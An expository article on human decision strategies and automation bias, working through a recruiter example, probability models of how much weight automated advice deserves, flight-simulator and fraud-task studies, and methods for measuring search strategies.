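# Decision strategies and automation bias: how weighing all the evidence or relying on a single cue affects reliance on automated advice

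## Decision strategies and automation bias: the basic ideas

A decision strategy is a procedure for using information about several options to choose one. Psychologists classify these strategies by whether they allow trade-offs. In a compensatory strategy, a good value on one attribute can offset a bad value on another, so a car's comfort can make up for its fuel bill. In a non-compensatory strategy, nothing can offset a bad value on a decisive attribute. Automation bias, a concept from research on cockpits and other automated workplaces, is the use of a machine's output as a substitute for one's own search and checking. It leads to errors when the machine is wrong or fails to signal a problem. A practical question connecting the two ideas is whether people who weigh all the evidence follow wrong automated advice less often than people who decide on one or two pieces of it.

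### Four strategies and one wrong ranking

Suppose a recruiter is choosing one of three applicants for a job. Each applicant has scores from 0 to 10 on four attributes, and each attribute has a weight that correctly reflects its importance. The recruiter's screen lists the applicants in the order an AI system ranked them, but the AI has put the wrong applicant first.

| AI rank | Applicant | Work sample (weight 4) | Experience (weight 3) | Interview (weight 2) | References (weight 1) |
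|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clara | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | Ben | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | Anna | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The weighted additive rule is the standard compensatory strategy. The recruiter multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Clara gets 20 + 12 + 12 + 9 = 53, Ben gets 69, and Anna gets 55. Ben is the right choice, and his experience makes up for his ordinary references.

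Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced take-the-best in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). They designed it for questions with a correct answer, such as which of two cities is larger. A cue is any piece of information that points towards one option, and its validity is the probability that it points the right way. The person looks at the most valid cue first. If that cue favours one option, they choose it and stop searching. Otherwise, they move on to the next most valid cue. If the work sample is the most valid cue, the recruiter reads three scores and picks Anna without considering her 2 for experience.

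*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) introduced the decision strategy of the same name. In the version that Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated on a computer in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, the person starts with the most important attribute, drops every option below a cutoff, and continues with the next attribute until one option remains. With a cutoff of 5, all three applicants pass on the work sample. Clara and Anna then fall below the cutoff on experience, which leaves Ben.

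Satisficing means examining options one after another and taking the first that is good enough. The recruiter starts at the top of the screen with a cutoff of 3 on every attribute. Clara passes all four, so the recruiter hires her and never opens the other files. (The two cutoffs are not arbitrary: on a scale a hundred times as fine, from 0 to 1000, Payne and colleagues' pilot runs gave the best balance of accuracy and effort at 500 for elimination by aspects and 300 for satisficing.)

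| Strategy | Choice | Scores read, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive rule | Ben | 12 |
| Take-the-best | Anna | 3 |
| Elimination by aspects | Ben | 6 |
| Satisficing, from the top of the list | Clara | 4 |

Researchers design tables like this so that different strategies lead to different choices, which lets them infer a strategy from a choice. *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*, for instance, used a comparison of three washing machines in which weighing all the features, counting them and taking the best each led to a different machine.

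Reading less of the information is not always a handicap. In Payne and colleagues' simulation, elimination by aspects took about 85 elementary mental steps, such as reading or comparing a value, compared with 160 for the weighted additive rule. It still achieved roughly two thirds of the weighted additive rule's improvement over random choice. When the attributes' weights were very unequal, choosing the best option on the most important attribute achieved about 90% of that improvement with about 40% of the effort.

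### The ranking as one more cue

So far the recruiter has treated the AI's ordering only as a list. But a recommendation is also a cue, and its effect on the decision depends on where the recruiter places it among the other cues.

A recruiter who uses take-the-best and believes the ranking is the most valid cue picks Clara without reading a single score. If the recruiter believes the work sample is more valid, they pick Anna and ignore the AI. Weighing everything does not guarantee the right answer either. If the ranking is added as a fifth attribute with weight *w*, worth 10 points for first place, 5 for second and 0 for third, Clara's total becomes 53 + 10*w* and Ben's 69 + 5*w*, so Clara overtakes Ben once *w* exceeds 3.2. A recruiter who gives the ranking a weight of 4, the same as the work sample, gets 93 for Clara and 89 for Ben, and follows the wrong advice.

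Sometimes one cue should outweigh all the others combined. *When even the smartest fail to prioritise* (2022) gives a football example. One fan, who has been right in 80% of past bets, predicts a win for Team A. Two others, each right in 60%, predict a win for Team B. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance gives their predictions weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With 100 euros at stake, the weighted total is 30 for Team A and 20 for Team B. The weighted additive rule and take-the-best both choose Team A, because the two weaker cues together weigh less than the strong one.

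People often keep consulting weak cues when one strong cue would be enough. *When even the smartest fail to prioritise* (2022) reports an experiment with 49 doctoral students, postdocs and lecturers, who earned money for each correct decision. One cue had a validity of 0.86 and the other two 0.56. Participants looked up twice as much information as they needed, and when the weak cues contradicted the strong one, some moved away from the better answer. If the strong cue is a machine's advice, a person who keeps consulting weaker evidence may reject good advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice.

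### Good enough and little information

A person who satisfices may still use a lot of information. In Simon's original idea of satisficing, the search stops at the first option that meets a standard, which limits the number of options, but the person may study each of them thoroughly. Take-the-best instead limits the number of cues. It compares all the options on each cue it uses and stops at the first cue that separates them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein present take-the-best as a satisficing algorithm and point to the close parallel between the two stopping rules, both of which save effort by ending the search early.

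How much a satisficer reads therefore depends on the standard and on luck. If Clara had fallen short only on references, the recruiter would have read eight scores, all of Clara's and all of Ben's, before hiring Ben. *Measurements of Rationality* similarly points out that rules setting a minimum on every relevant attribute are non-compensatory but require reading the information as systematically as weighing does. The survey of simple heuristics in *How much information* likewise lists one-reason decisions, elimination and quick sequential search as separate classes.

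The difference matters for automated advice because a ranking sets the order in which people look at the options. The satisficing recruiter chose Clara only because the AI had put her at the top. With the same files in alphabetical order and the same cutoff of 3, Anna fails on experience, Ben passes on everything, and the recruiter hires Ben after checking six scores. A satisficer can therefore end up with the AI's wrong choice without trusting the AI's judgement. Raising the cutoff to 5 would also have ruled Clara out, since she then fails on her second score.

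### Automation bias and its two errors

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues' 1998 definition, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice although other available information contradicts it, as when the recruiter hires Clara even though Ben's better scores are one click away. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if the AI system also checks certificates for forgery and misses a fake, a recruiter makes an omission error by not looking at the certificate and so missing an odd date they would have noticed without the system.

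An error counts as automation bias only if the contradicting information was within reach. If the recruiter had only the ranking, hiring Clara would be a mistake but not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. The two forms fit the decision strategies fairly well, although this match is inferred from the definitions and the paper did not test it. Take-the-best with the ranking as its top cue would produce the weak form. A person who weighs all the evidence but gives the machine too much weight would be expected to show the strong form.

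### The flight-simulator experiment

Much of the later evidence builds on a simulated flight experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. Their main job was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, which demanded constant attention. Meanwhile, 100 events came up on a map and a set of gauges, and each required pressing a particular button.

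Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It was right on 88 events. On six others it gave no prompt, creating chances for omission errors, and on another six it gave a wrong instruction, creating chances for commission errors. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), which are commission errors. The NASA report's discussion gives these students "65% accuracy" on the unannounced events, but that does not fit 2.44 misses out of six and looks like a mistake, since 65% is the commission rate. Commission errors have no unaided comparison because students without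 the aid had no instructions to follow.

Over the whole session, however, the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The unaided students did better on the events where the aid failed. An aid that is usually right can raise total accuracy and still cause errors that would not otherwise occur, so a count of commission errors alone is weak evidence of whether people should have used it.

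The experiment did not measure decision strategies, but relying on a single source is not enough to explain the 65%, because a student who relied only on the gauges and map would have made no commission errors. The students must also have used the aid in place of instruments they knew were better. The joystick task gave them a reason to, since glancing at a message takes less attention than constantly watching the instruments. Students who agreed more strongly on a questionnaire that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring also tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66 among 39 students). But they answered the questionnaire after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

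Experienced people do this too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire message. Five other indicators of fire were available, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots of them. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. These pilots later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they had not used the strategy they endorsed.

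### Three meanings of "maximising"

The word "maximiser" has at least three meanings, which makes it harder to find research on whether maximisers resist automation bias.

In economics and much of decision theory, maximising means finding the option with the highest total value, which in practice means weighing all the relevant information. The weighted additive rule maximises in this sense. But the term is used loosely even in these fields. Gigerenzer and Goldstein use "maximizing rule" for the last step of take-the-best, in which the person just picks the option with the favourable cue.

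In personality research, a maximiser is someone who scores high on a questionnaire about seeking the best possible option. People can pursue that goal in different ways. A recruiter who really wants the best applicant might study every file, or might choose the applicant the AI ranks first because that seems the surest way to find the best person. From here on, "maximiser" refers only to this trait.

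In research on repeated guessing, "maximizing" means always choosing the answer that is more likely to be right. Applied to advice, it means always following the more reliable source. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied how people use aids that are right 93% of the time in decisions with two possible answers. Someone with no other information who always follows such an aid will be right in 93% of cases. Someone who follows it in a random 93% of cases and goes against it in the rest will be right in only about 87% (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07). Always following the aid is the better policy, but it produces a wrong answer every time the aid is wrong.

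So a "maximiser" could be either the person most likely to catch the error in the recruiter's ranking or the person certain to repeat it, depending on which meaning an author intends.

### The question

A person's decision strategy may affect how often they follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this idea some initial support, describing the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. But that finding is about people in general, and it does not establish that people who habitually weigh all the evidence are less likely to follow wrong advice than those who don't.

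The individual results in Skitka's report are at least consistent with such differences. The aided students all received the same six wrong instructions, but 46% followed five or six, while about a quarter followed two or fewer. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that some people may be innately more vigilant than others, and left the question to further research.

Payne and colleagues stress that the same person uses a compensatory strategy on one occasion and a non-compensatory one on another, depending on the number of options, the time available and other features of the task. "A person's strategy" may therefore mean a habit or only what that person did on one occasion. Researchers also cannot infer the strategy from the choice alone. A recruiter who hires Clara may have stopped at the first acceptable file, treated the ranking as the one decisive cue, or weighed all the scores and given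 the AI a weight of 4. Researchers have to establish which strategy the recruiter used separately from whether the recruiter accepted the advice. They also have to include cases in which the advice is right, since a recruiter who ignores every ranking will never make a commission error but will lose a good deal of useful help.

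## What theory predicts about strategy and reliance

Even someone who weighs all the evidence perfectly will follow a good deal of wrong advice. We can calculate how much with simple probability, treating the machine's recommendation as one cue among others and working out how much weight it should get. We can then compare real people against this standard.

### How much weight advice deserves

When one of two options is right and both are equally likely at the start, a cue that is right with probability *r* multiplies the odds on the option it points to by *r*/(1 − *r*). An aid that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and a cue that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by about 2.33. These factors can be multiplied together only if the cues err independently, so that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely.

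Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each cue then has a weight of ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), its log-odds, which is 2.20 for the aid and 0.85 for the 70% cue. A cue that is right half the time has a weight of zero. The user adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. This is the weighted additive rule with the best possible weights. Forst and Glöckner (2026) use the same standard for a correct choice in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* and call it "naive Bayes".

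Suppose the user has the 90% aid and three cues of their own, each right 70% of the time. The three cues together weigh 2.54, slightly more than the aid, but any two weigh only 1.69. A user who weighs everything correctly therefore overrides the aid only when all three cues oppose it.

When the aid is wrong, all three cues oppose it in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and the user follows the wrong advice in the other 65.7%. When the aid is right, all three oppose it in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. The user's accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.343 = 91%. The table compares this user with four others.

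| User | Correct choices | Agrees with wrong advice | Rejects right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighs everything by log-odds | 91% | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| Counts all four cues equally and tosses a coin for ties | 84.7% | 43.7% | 12.2% |
| Goes with the majority of their own three cues | 78.4% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Decides on one cue of their own | 70% | 30% | 30% |

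Over 1000 decisions, the aid is wrong 100 times. The user with the best weights catches 34 of those errors and rejects 24 correct recommendations, a net gain of 10 correct decisions compared with following the aid every time. The user who weights all cues equally catches 56 errors but rejects 109 correct recommendations, a net loss of 53. Both use compensatory strategies. The second user follows wrong advice less often only because they give the aid too little weight.

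A user who makes no mistakes of reasoning still follows 65.7% of wrong advice. In 63 of every 100 cases of wrong advice, this user sees one or two cues that contradict the aid and follows it anyway. Following the aid was the better choice each time, even though it looks just like the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. With two cues against it and one for it, the aid is still right 79% of the time.

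Theory gives no general reason to expect one-cue strategies to increase over-reliance, because their effect depends on which cue comes first. Users who always follow the aid and users who decide on one cue of their own both use a one-cue strategy, but the former follow all the wrong advice and the latter agree with 30% of it. Users who weigh everything correctly fall in between. Strict take-the-best starts with the most valid cue, which here is the aid, so a user who starts with a 70% cue of their own must have misjudged the aid, distrusted it or made up their mind before seeing it.

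### A more accurate aid

An aid that is right 97% of the time has a weight of 3.48. Four of the user's cues together weigh 3.39, so overriding the aid takes five cues that all contradict it. A user with only three cues never has grounds to override it. Even if they weigh all the evidence perfectly, they will make the same choices, and the same errors, as someone who follows the aid blindly.

With five cues, the careful weigher follows 83.2% of the wrong advice, rejects 0.24% of the right advice and is 97.3% accurate. In 1000 decisions, they catch 5 of the aid's 30 errors and reject about 2 of its right answers. The user who relies on one cue of their own still agrees with only 30% of the wrong advice, but is now 27 percentage points less accurate than the aid.

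The exact weights matter more as the aid improves. Subtracting 50% from each validity, as in the football example, gives a 97% aid a weight of 0.47 and each 70% cue a weight of 0.2. Three unanimous cues would then override the aid, and the user's accuracy would fall to 95.4%. With the 90% aid, both ways of weighting lead to the same choices.

### When the aid and the user make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. A recruiter and an AI system that both read the same exaggerated CV will tend to go wrong together.

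Checking three more cues adds little protection if they all draw on the information that misled the aid. Suppose the user's three cues are still right 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the 90%-accurate aid is wrong. A user who keeps the old weights now follows 87.5% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy drops to 89.3%, slightly below the aid's own. Even when all three cues oppose the aid, it is right about 61% of the time, so the user would do better never to override it.

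Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues (2025), in *Normative or Confirmative*, express the same limit as sensitivity, or *d′*, which measures how well someone can tell two states apart. If a user has a sensitivity of 1.5, an aid has a sensitivity of 2, and their evidence is independent, their joint sensitivity is at most √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If the aid gives only a yes or a no, the formula subtracts 0.3 × 1.5 × 2 under the root, which lowers the limit to about 2.3. If both see the same evidence, their joint sensitivity can't exceed the aid's 2.

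In one experiment, 456 people judged from a severity score whether a patient needed treatment, and they could buy a yes-or-no aid. People performed worse with the aid the more its evidence overlapped with the score, especially when the aid was good. When the evidence overlapped, the aid's false alarms fell on patients with high scores, whom users were already inclined to treat, so the false alarms were hard to spot. Participants bought the aid less often when the overlap was greater, but those with the weakest aid trusted it most when it fully duplicated their own information.

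### Effort against accuracy

The calculations so far assume that reading takes no effort. Payne and colleagues developed the effort-accuracy account of strategy choice, and Beach and Mitchell had proposed a similar one in 1978. According to this account, people choose a strategy by weighing the accuracy they expect from it against the mental effort it takes.

An accurate aid reduces the benefit of reading more cues. Without an aid, reading three 70% cues instead of one raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. With a 90% aid, reading all three raises it from 90% to 91%. If a right choice is worth 100 euros more than a wrong one, reading those three cues is worth 1 euro. With a 97% aid, reading five cues is worth 27 cents. The account predicts that people will check less as aids get better, which is sensible when the stakes are small. If the difference is 100,000 euros, reading three cues alongside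 the 90% aid is worth 1,000 euros, and people should start checking again.

Research without automated aids gives this some support. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (2022) reviews a model that penalizes each mental operation. The model predicted more use of simple heuristics when one outcome was much more likely than the others, and when the stakes were low. A very reliable aid similarly makes one answer much more likely than the others. In two experiments in *Pre-decisional information search adaptation through planning and finetuning*, with 78 and 84 people, participants who paid for each observation could adapt how many they bought to the ratio of cost to reward.

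Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013), in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, raise two objections to this account. One is that comparing the advantages and disadvantages of strategies is itself a decision, so people would first need a way to make it. The other is that more effort does not always improve accuracy.

One alternative is that people learn strategies from feedback. This could make over-reliance more likely, because someone using an aid that is 97% accurate has a better than even chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 decisions. They may stop checking the aid before they reach a case where checking would have helped.

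Another alternative replaces the set of strategies with a single process that has an adjustable stopping point. *When even the smartest fail to prioritise* describes one such model, by Lee and Cummins (2004), in which a person collects evidence until it passes a threshold. Any single cue is enough when the threshold is low, as in take-the-best, while a high threshold means the person reads all the cues.

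In the example, a person with a threshold of 2 who reads the 90% aid first stops there, because 2.20 exceeds the threshold. If the same person starts with their own cues, they need three that agree to stop without consulting the aid. One person could therefore look like a blind follower and another with the same threshold like a careful weigher, simply because their screens present the information in a different order.

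### Satisficing down a machine's list

A machine's ranking can influence even a satisficer who gives the machine's judgement no weight, as it influenced the recruiter who hired Clara. The size of the effect depends on the user's standard for a good enough option.

Suppose each option has a 60% chance of meeting the user's standard, whatever its rank. Reading from the top, the user picks the first option 60% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9.6%. About 94% of choices come from the top three, however long the list is. If a stricter standard lets only 20% of options pass, the top three account for 49%. In practice, options near the top of a good ranking would pass more often than the rest, which would concentrate the choices further.

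A satisficer who starts at the top of the list follows a wrong top recommendation whenever that option is good enough. When the machine is wrong, they follow it equally often whether its overall accuracy is 60% or 97%, provided its wrong choices look equally acceptable. So a warning that the ranking is unreliable should reduce reliance in someone who weighs the ranking as a cue, but not in a satisficer, unless the warning leads them to raise their standard or start further down. Shuffling the list should change the satisficer's choices but not the weigher's, as long as the machine's scores stay visible. These predictions follow from the definitions of the strategies, not from experiments.

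### The Birmingham model of information search

The accounts above mostly start from a set of known strategies. *Interaction as an emergent property of a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Howes, Chen and colleagues, 2017) instead describes a way to calculate the best sequence of look-ups for a particular screen and let the strategy emerge from that. A partially observable Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a problem in which someone acts step by step without knowing the true state of the world.

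The task was to block or allow a credit card transaction. Nine cues, such as the transaction amount, each indicated fraud or no fraud. The best cue had a validity of 0.85, the next two 0.70 and 0.65, and the other six 0.60 or 0.55. At each step, the model either looked at a cue or made the decision, and after each look it updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Looking took time, and a wrong decision added the time of another trial, because the participants had to complete 100 correct trials as fast as they could. A learning algorithm started with random actions and ran through simulated trials until its performance stopped improving.

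The model's best strategy was to look at about six cues when all of them were visible as text, but just under four when each one required a click and a 1.5-second wait. When the cues had visible colour codes, the best strategy was to look directly at only about three, because people can pick up colour in their peripheral vision. The participants' searches followed the same pattern.

In this task, the best strategy was a weighted combination of the few best cues, which outperformed both take-the-best and the full weighted additive rule. The cues' log-odds weights help to explain why. The best cue has a weight of 1.73, so the next two cues, which total 1.47, cannot overturn it, but the next three, which total 1.87, can. The weakest cues change the decision too rarely to justify the time they take.

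*Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018), also from Birmingham, applies sequential modelling to automation that may be wrong. It compares search and decision strategies at different levels of information reliability and concludes that adapting the strategy to the reliability makes sense. The user's problem is then more about how best to use a recommendation than whether to accept or reject it.

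In the example with the 90% aid, a user could adapt this way by reading the advice, then opening their own cues one at a time and stopping as soon as one agrees with the aid, because the remaining cues can no longer outweigh it. This gives the same 91% accuracy as reading all three cues but takes only 1.47 look-ups on average. In 66% of cases, the first cue supports the aid and the user stops there. This strategy needs the fewest look-ups to match the accuracy of weighing all the evidence, though an observer might call it a careless search for confirmation.

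People do not always adapt this well. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* (Starke and Baber, 2020), 36 people did a fraud task with an aid whose reliability they knew. They searched half as much when the aid was 100% reliable, but most measures of search did not change when it was 90% or 80% reliable, and people were then correct less often than the aid. Similarly, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found that people made nearly ideal use of a 60% reliable aid but very inefficient use of better ones. In *Joint human automation decision making in road traffic management*, however, participants with a highly reliable aid tended to accept its suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong.

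### Fast weighing

The effort-accuracy account assumes that weighing many cues takes a lot of effort. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch dispute this with a theory called parallel constraint satisfaction, which describes a decision as a network with a node for each cue and option. Each cue activates the option it favours and inhibits the other, and more valid cues have more influence. Activation flows back and forth until the network settles on one option.

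All the cues act at once, so the time a decision takes depends on how well they fit together, not on how many there are. An extra cue can speed up the decision if it agrees with the rest. The result resembles a weighted sum, though the person never consciously calculates one.

Forst and Glöckner tested the theory on 128 people, who each made 60 choices between two stocks. The screen showed all four experts' ratings of the stocks and how often each expert had been right. The researchers asked roughly half the participants to decide intuitively and quickly, and the others to take their time. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds on average and chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91% for the deliberate group.

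Parallel constraint satisfaction best described 59% of the participants and the weighted additive rule 28%. The other 13% fitted take-the-best or counting the cues equally. The instructions made no significant difference to these proportions. Choices alone could not have distinguished the strategies, since each strategy predicted more than 80% of them, so the classification also used decision times and confidence. People took longer when the ratings conflicted, which a step-by-step weighted sum does not predict, because there were always four experts.

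In the 2026 conference paper *Fast Weighted Compensatory Information Integration Also in Highly Complex Decisions*, Lisovoj and Glöckner extended the test to 6 and 12 cues. Compensatory strategies best described more than 70% of their 212 participants, and parallel constraint satisfaction again gave the most accurate predictions.

If weighing can be this easy, a person who uses one cue is not necessarily lazy or careless. Leaving information out may take more resolve than using it. *When even the smartest fail to prioritise* quotes the psychologist Arndt Bröder's view that "it is a deliberate decision to ignore information". Someone who weighs all the ratings on a screen in under six seconds has also not necessarily checked any of them. A compensatory strategy is a way of combining information, whereas verification requires looking at the information behind the recommendation.

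The theory also suggests that weighing could increase over-reliance. Because activation flows in both directions, the leading option strengthens the cues that support it and weakens the others. Forst and Glöckner point to earlier findings that people re-evaluate the evidence while deciding instead of just adding it up. If a 90% aid weakened the user's three 70% cues in this way, a loss of about 14% of their weight would be enough to stop the user from ever overriding it. The user would then follow all of the aid's wrong advice while feeling that they had considered everything. This is an inference from the theory, since these experiments had no automated aid.

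### When evidence takes effort to find

In the stock experiment, participants could see all the information at once. Söllner and colleagues argue that fast weighing depends on this. In three experiments, they varied how hard the information was to find. In the first, participants used four cues to judge which of two fictitious cities was larger. Some saw the cues in a table. Others saw letters scattered over a grey "map" of each city, and a third group had to find the relevant letters among 10 to 14 irrelevant ones.

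People used fast, automatic weighing more often with the table and step-by-step strategies more often when they had to search. In the later experiments, this difference came from the amount of searching rather than the map itself. Step-by-step strategies include a deliberate weighted sum as well as take-the-best, so people who have to search do not necessarily rely on a single cue. Because strategy use changed with searching, findings from open tables may not carry over to work in which the evidence is spread over several files. Söllner and colleagues also note that the theory does not easily explain decisions from memory, where some people seem to use take-the-best, checking one cue at a time.

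Many decision aids mix the two conditions by showing the recommendation but keeping the evidence behind a click. The user can then include the recommendation in the fast weighing immediately, while the evidence against it has no effect until the user looks for it. Even a person who habitually weighs everything in view might therefore rely on a single cue, the recommendation.

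## How strategies and over-reliance are measured

Psychologists infer decision strategies from records of search, patterns of choices and questionnaires, and these sources often disagree. For example, a recruiter may weigh everything on the screen but never open the files behind it. A log of clicks would suggest that this recruiter read only the AI's recommendation and so relied on a single cue. On a questionnaire, the same person may honestly report that they like to consider everything before deciding. Over-reliance has to be measured separately, because a person can agree with wrong advice without having been influenced by it.

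### Records of search

Process tracing means inferring a strategy from the record of which information a person viewed, in what order and for how long. The usual tool is an information board, a table of covered cells that the person uncovers with a mouse. Eye-trackers produce a similar record from an uncovered table by logging where the eyes rest. A board is cheaper, but having to click can change the behaviour under study, as it did in Howes and colleagues' fraud task.

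Researchers mostly look at how much a person opened, how evenly they spread their reading across the options, and in which direction they moved. For the recruiter choosing between Clara, Ben and Anna on four attributes, the strategies would leave these traces:

| Strategy | Order of reading | Scores opened, out of 12 | Clara / Ben / Anna | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive rule | Applicant by applicant | 12 | 4 / 4 / 4 | +1 |
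| Weighted additive rule | Attribute by attribute | 12 | 4 / 4 / 4 | −1 |
| Take-the-best | Attribute by attribute | 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | −1 |
| Elimination by aspects | Attribute by attribute | 6 | 2 / 2 / 2 | −1 |
| Satisficing | Applicant by applicant | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | +1 |

The last column is the search index, which John Payne proposed in 1976. Take the number of moves from one attribute to another within the same option, subtract the number of moves from one option to another within the same attribute, and divide by the sum of the two. A recruiter who makes 8 moves within applicants and 3 within attributes scores (8 − 3)/(8 + 3) = 0.45. Diagonal moves, which change both the applicant and the attribute, don't count. (The table assumes that the recruiter starts each new applicant or attribute from the top, which makes those jumps diagonal.)

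Researchers often read a positive index as a sign of a compensatory strategy and a negative one as a sign of a non-compensatory strategy. Perkovic, Bown and Kaptan (2018), in *Systematicity of Search Index*, warn against relying on this, because people can also carry out some compensatory strategies attribute by attribute. For example, the recruiter can compare Ben with Clara on one attribute at a time. Ben is 2 points ahead on the work sample (weight 4), 4 ahead on experience (weight 3), level on the interview and 4 behind on references (weight 1). That gives 8 + 12 + 0 − 4 = 16, the difference between their totals of 69 and 53. The recruiter has weighed all the evidence, but the index is −1. The satisficer has an index of +1 despite making no trade-offs. Reading order therefore limits which strategies a person could have used, but isn't enough to identify the one they did use.

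The index also depends on the shape of the table. In *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy* (1994), Böckenholt and Hynan studied how it behaves when people select information at random and found that it can mislead. If every cell is equally likely to come next, the expected index for *A* options and *D* attributes is (*D* − *A*)/(*D* + *A* − 2). This is 0.2 for the recruiter's table, 0.83 for two companies described by twelve indicators, and −0.5 for ten applicants with four scores each. A person clicking at random through a shortlist of ten would therefore look like someone comparing applicants on one attribute at a time. The 0.45 in the example isn't strong evidence of any strategy, since random clicking would produce 8 or more within-applicant moves out of 11 about 30% of the time.

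Their remedy was to express a search as a distance from random search, in standard deviations:

√*N* × [(*AD*/*N*)(*a* − *d*) − (*D* − *A*)] / √(*A*²(*D* − 1) + *D*²(*A* − 1))

Here *N* is the total number of moves, *a* is the number of moves within an option, and *d* is the number within an attribute. If the recruiter made 9 moves in addition to the 8 and the 3, the result is about 1.2, which chance could easily produce. Payne and Bettman objected that this measure depends on the length of a search as well as its direction. A search with only moves within applicants scores 2.9 after 4 moves and 5.7 after 16, although its direction is the same.

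Perkovic and colleagues focused on index values near zero, which very different searches can produce. One recruiter might read two files from top to bottom and then compare the two applicants attribute by attribute, while another might jump around the table and happen to make as many moves of one kind as of the other. To distinguish such searches, the researchers identify unbroken runs of the same kind of move, discount each run by the probability that it would arise by chance, and divide by the length of the whole search. The resulting index ranges from 0 for a random search to 1 for a fully systematic one. They tested it with 32 people who picked the most healthful of four alternatives from orderly or scrambled displays, and the results supported it. An older measure, by van Raaij, compares the first half of a search with the second, which can reveal when someone eliminates options first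 and then weighs those that remain.

None of these indices measures thinking directly. Having people think aloud gets closer to how they combine information, but talking can change the decision, and people sometimes report steps they never took. An information board also can't record whether someone reads a ranking that is always visible, because reading it takes no click.

### Classification from choices

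Search records don't show how people combine information, so researchers infer this from choices. They construct pairs of options for which the decision rules predict different choices, then work out which rule best predicts what a person chose. The simplest method is to count how often each rule's predictions match the person's choices, but most recent work uses Bayesian models, which also estimate how certain the classification is.

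Suppose that people who use a rule apply it correctly 80% of the time. Someone using the weighted additive rule is then four times as likely as someone using take-the-best to make a choice that fits only the weighted additive rule (0.8 against 0.2). Each such choice multiplies the odds in favor of the weighted additive rule by 4, and each opposite choice divides them by 4. If the odds start even and a person's choices fit the weighted additive rule on seven such pairs and take-the-best on three, the odds become 4⁴, or 256 to 1. With an error rate of 40%, each choice would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the same ten choices would give about 5 to 1. Pairs on which both rules predict the same choice don't change the odds. The real models estimate each person's error rate instead of assuming it, and they usually start by treating all the rules as equally likely.

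*Loan officers' decision strategies*, a preliminary conference paper by Boksem, Fattobene and colleagues, applied this method to 42 loan officers at a major Dutch bank. Each officer saw 30 pairs of fictional companies and chose the more creditworthy company in each pair. Twelve cues, each either good or bad, described each company. Six were financial, such as the ratio of debt to earnings, and six were qualitative, such as the management's track record. When the cues were given a senior colleague's weights, take-the-best gave a different answer from both compensatory rules on all 30 pairs. The officers afterwards ranked and rated the cues, and the model used each officer's own ratings to calculate what each rule predicted for that officer.

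The weighted additive rule fitted best for 62% of the officers, the equal-weight rule, which counts the good cues, for 21%, and take-the-best for 14%. One officer's result was a tie. Nearly every officer could be clearly classified as using a compensatory rule or not, but the specific rule was much less certain. For about half the officers, the best rule was less than three times as well supported as the runner-up. On average, the assigned rule matched 84% of an officer's choices, but one officer assigned the weighted additive rule went against it in more than half of their choices and probably used a strategy the model did not include.

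Eye-tracking of the same decisions showed that the officers fully inspected 10.6 of the 12 cues on average, which fits with weighing. But those classified as take-the-best users inspected 9.3, although one to three would have been enough under the senior colleague's ordering. Either they read nearly everything and then based their decision on one cue, or the classification is wrong for some of them. When reading the cues, 93% of the officers followed the screen layout in most trials, and only three mainly looked at important cues first. If layout affects reading this strongly, the position of an AI's recommendation on the screen could matter a good deal too, though the officers had no AI advice.

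Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed studies in which people could see all the information, and found that the share who used non-compensatory strategies ranged from 0% to 81%. In one group of airport customs officers, take-the-best described the decisions of almost two thirds better than a compensatory rule did. Pachur suspected that much of this spread came from differences in the number of attributes. People can take in up to about four objects at a glance but have to count larger numbers one by one, which makes adding up the evidence slow and error-prone.

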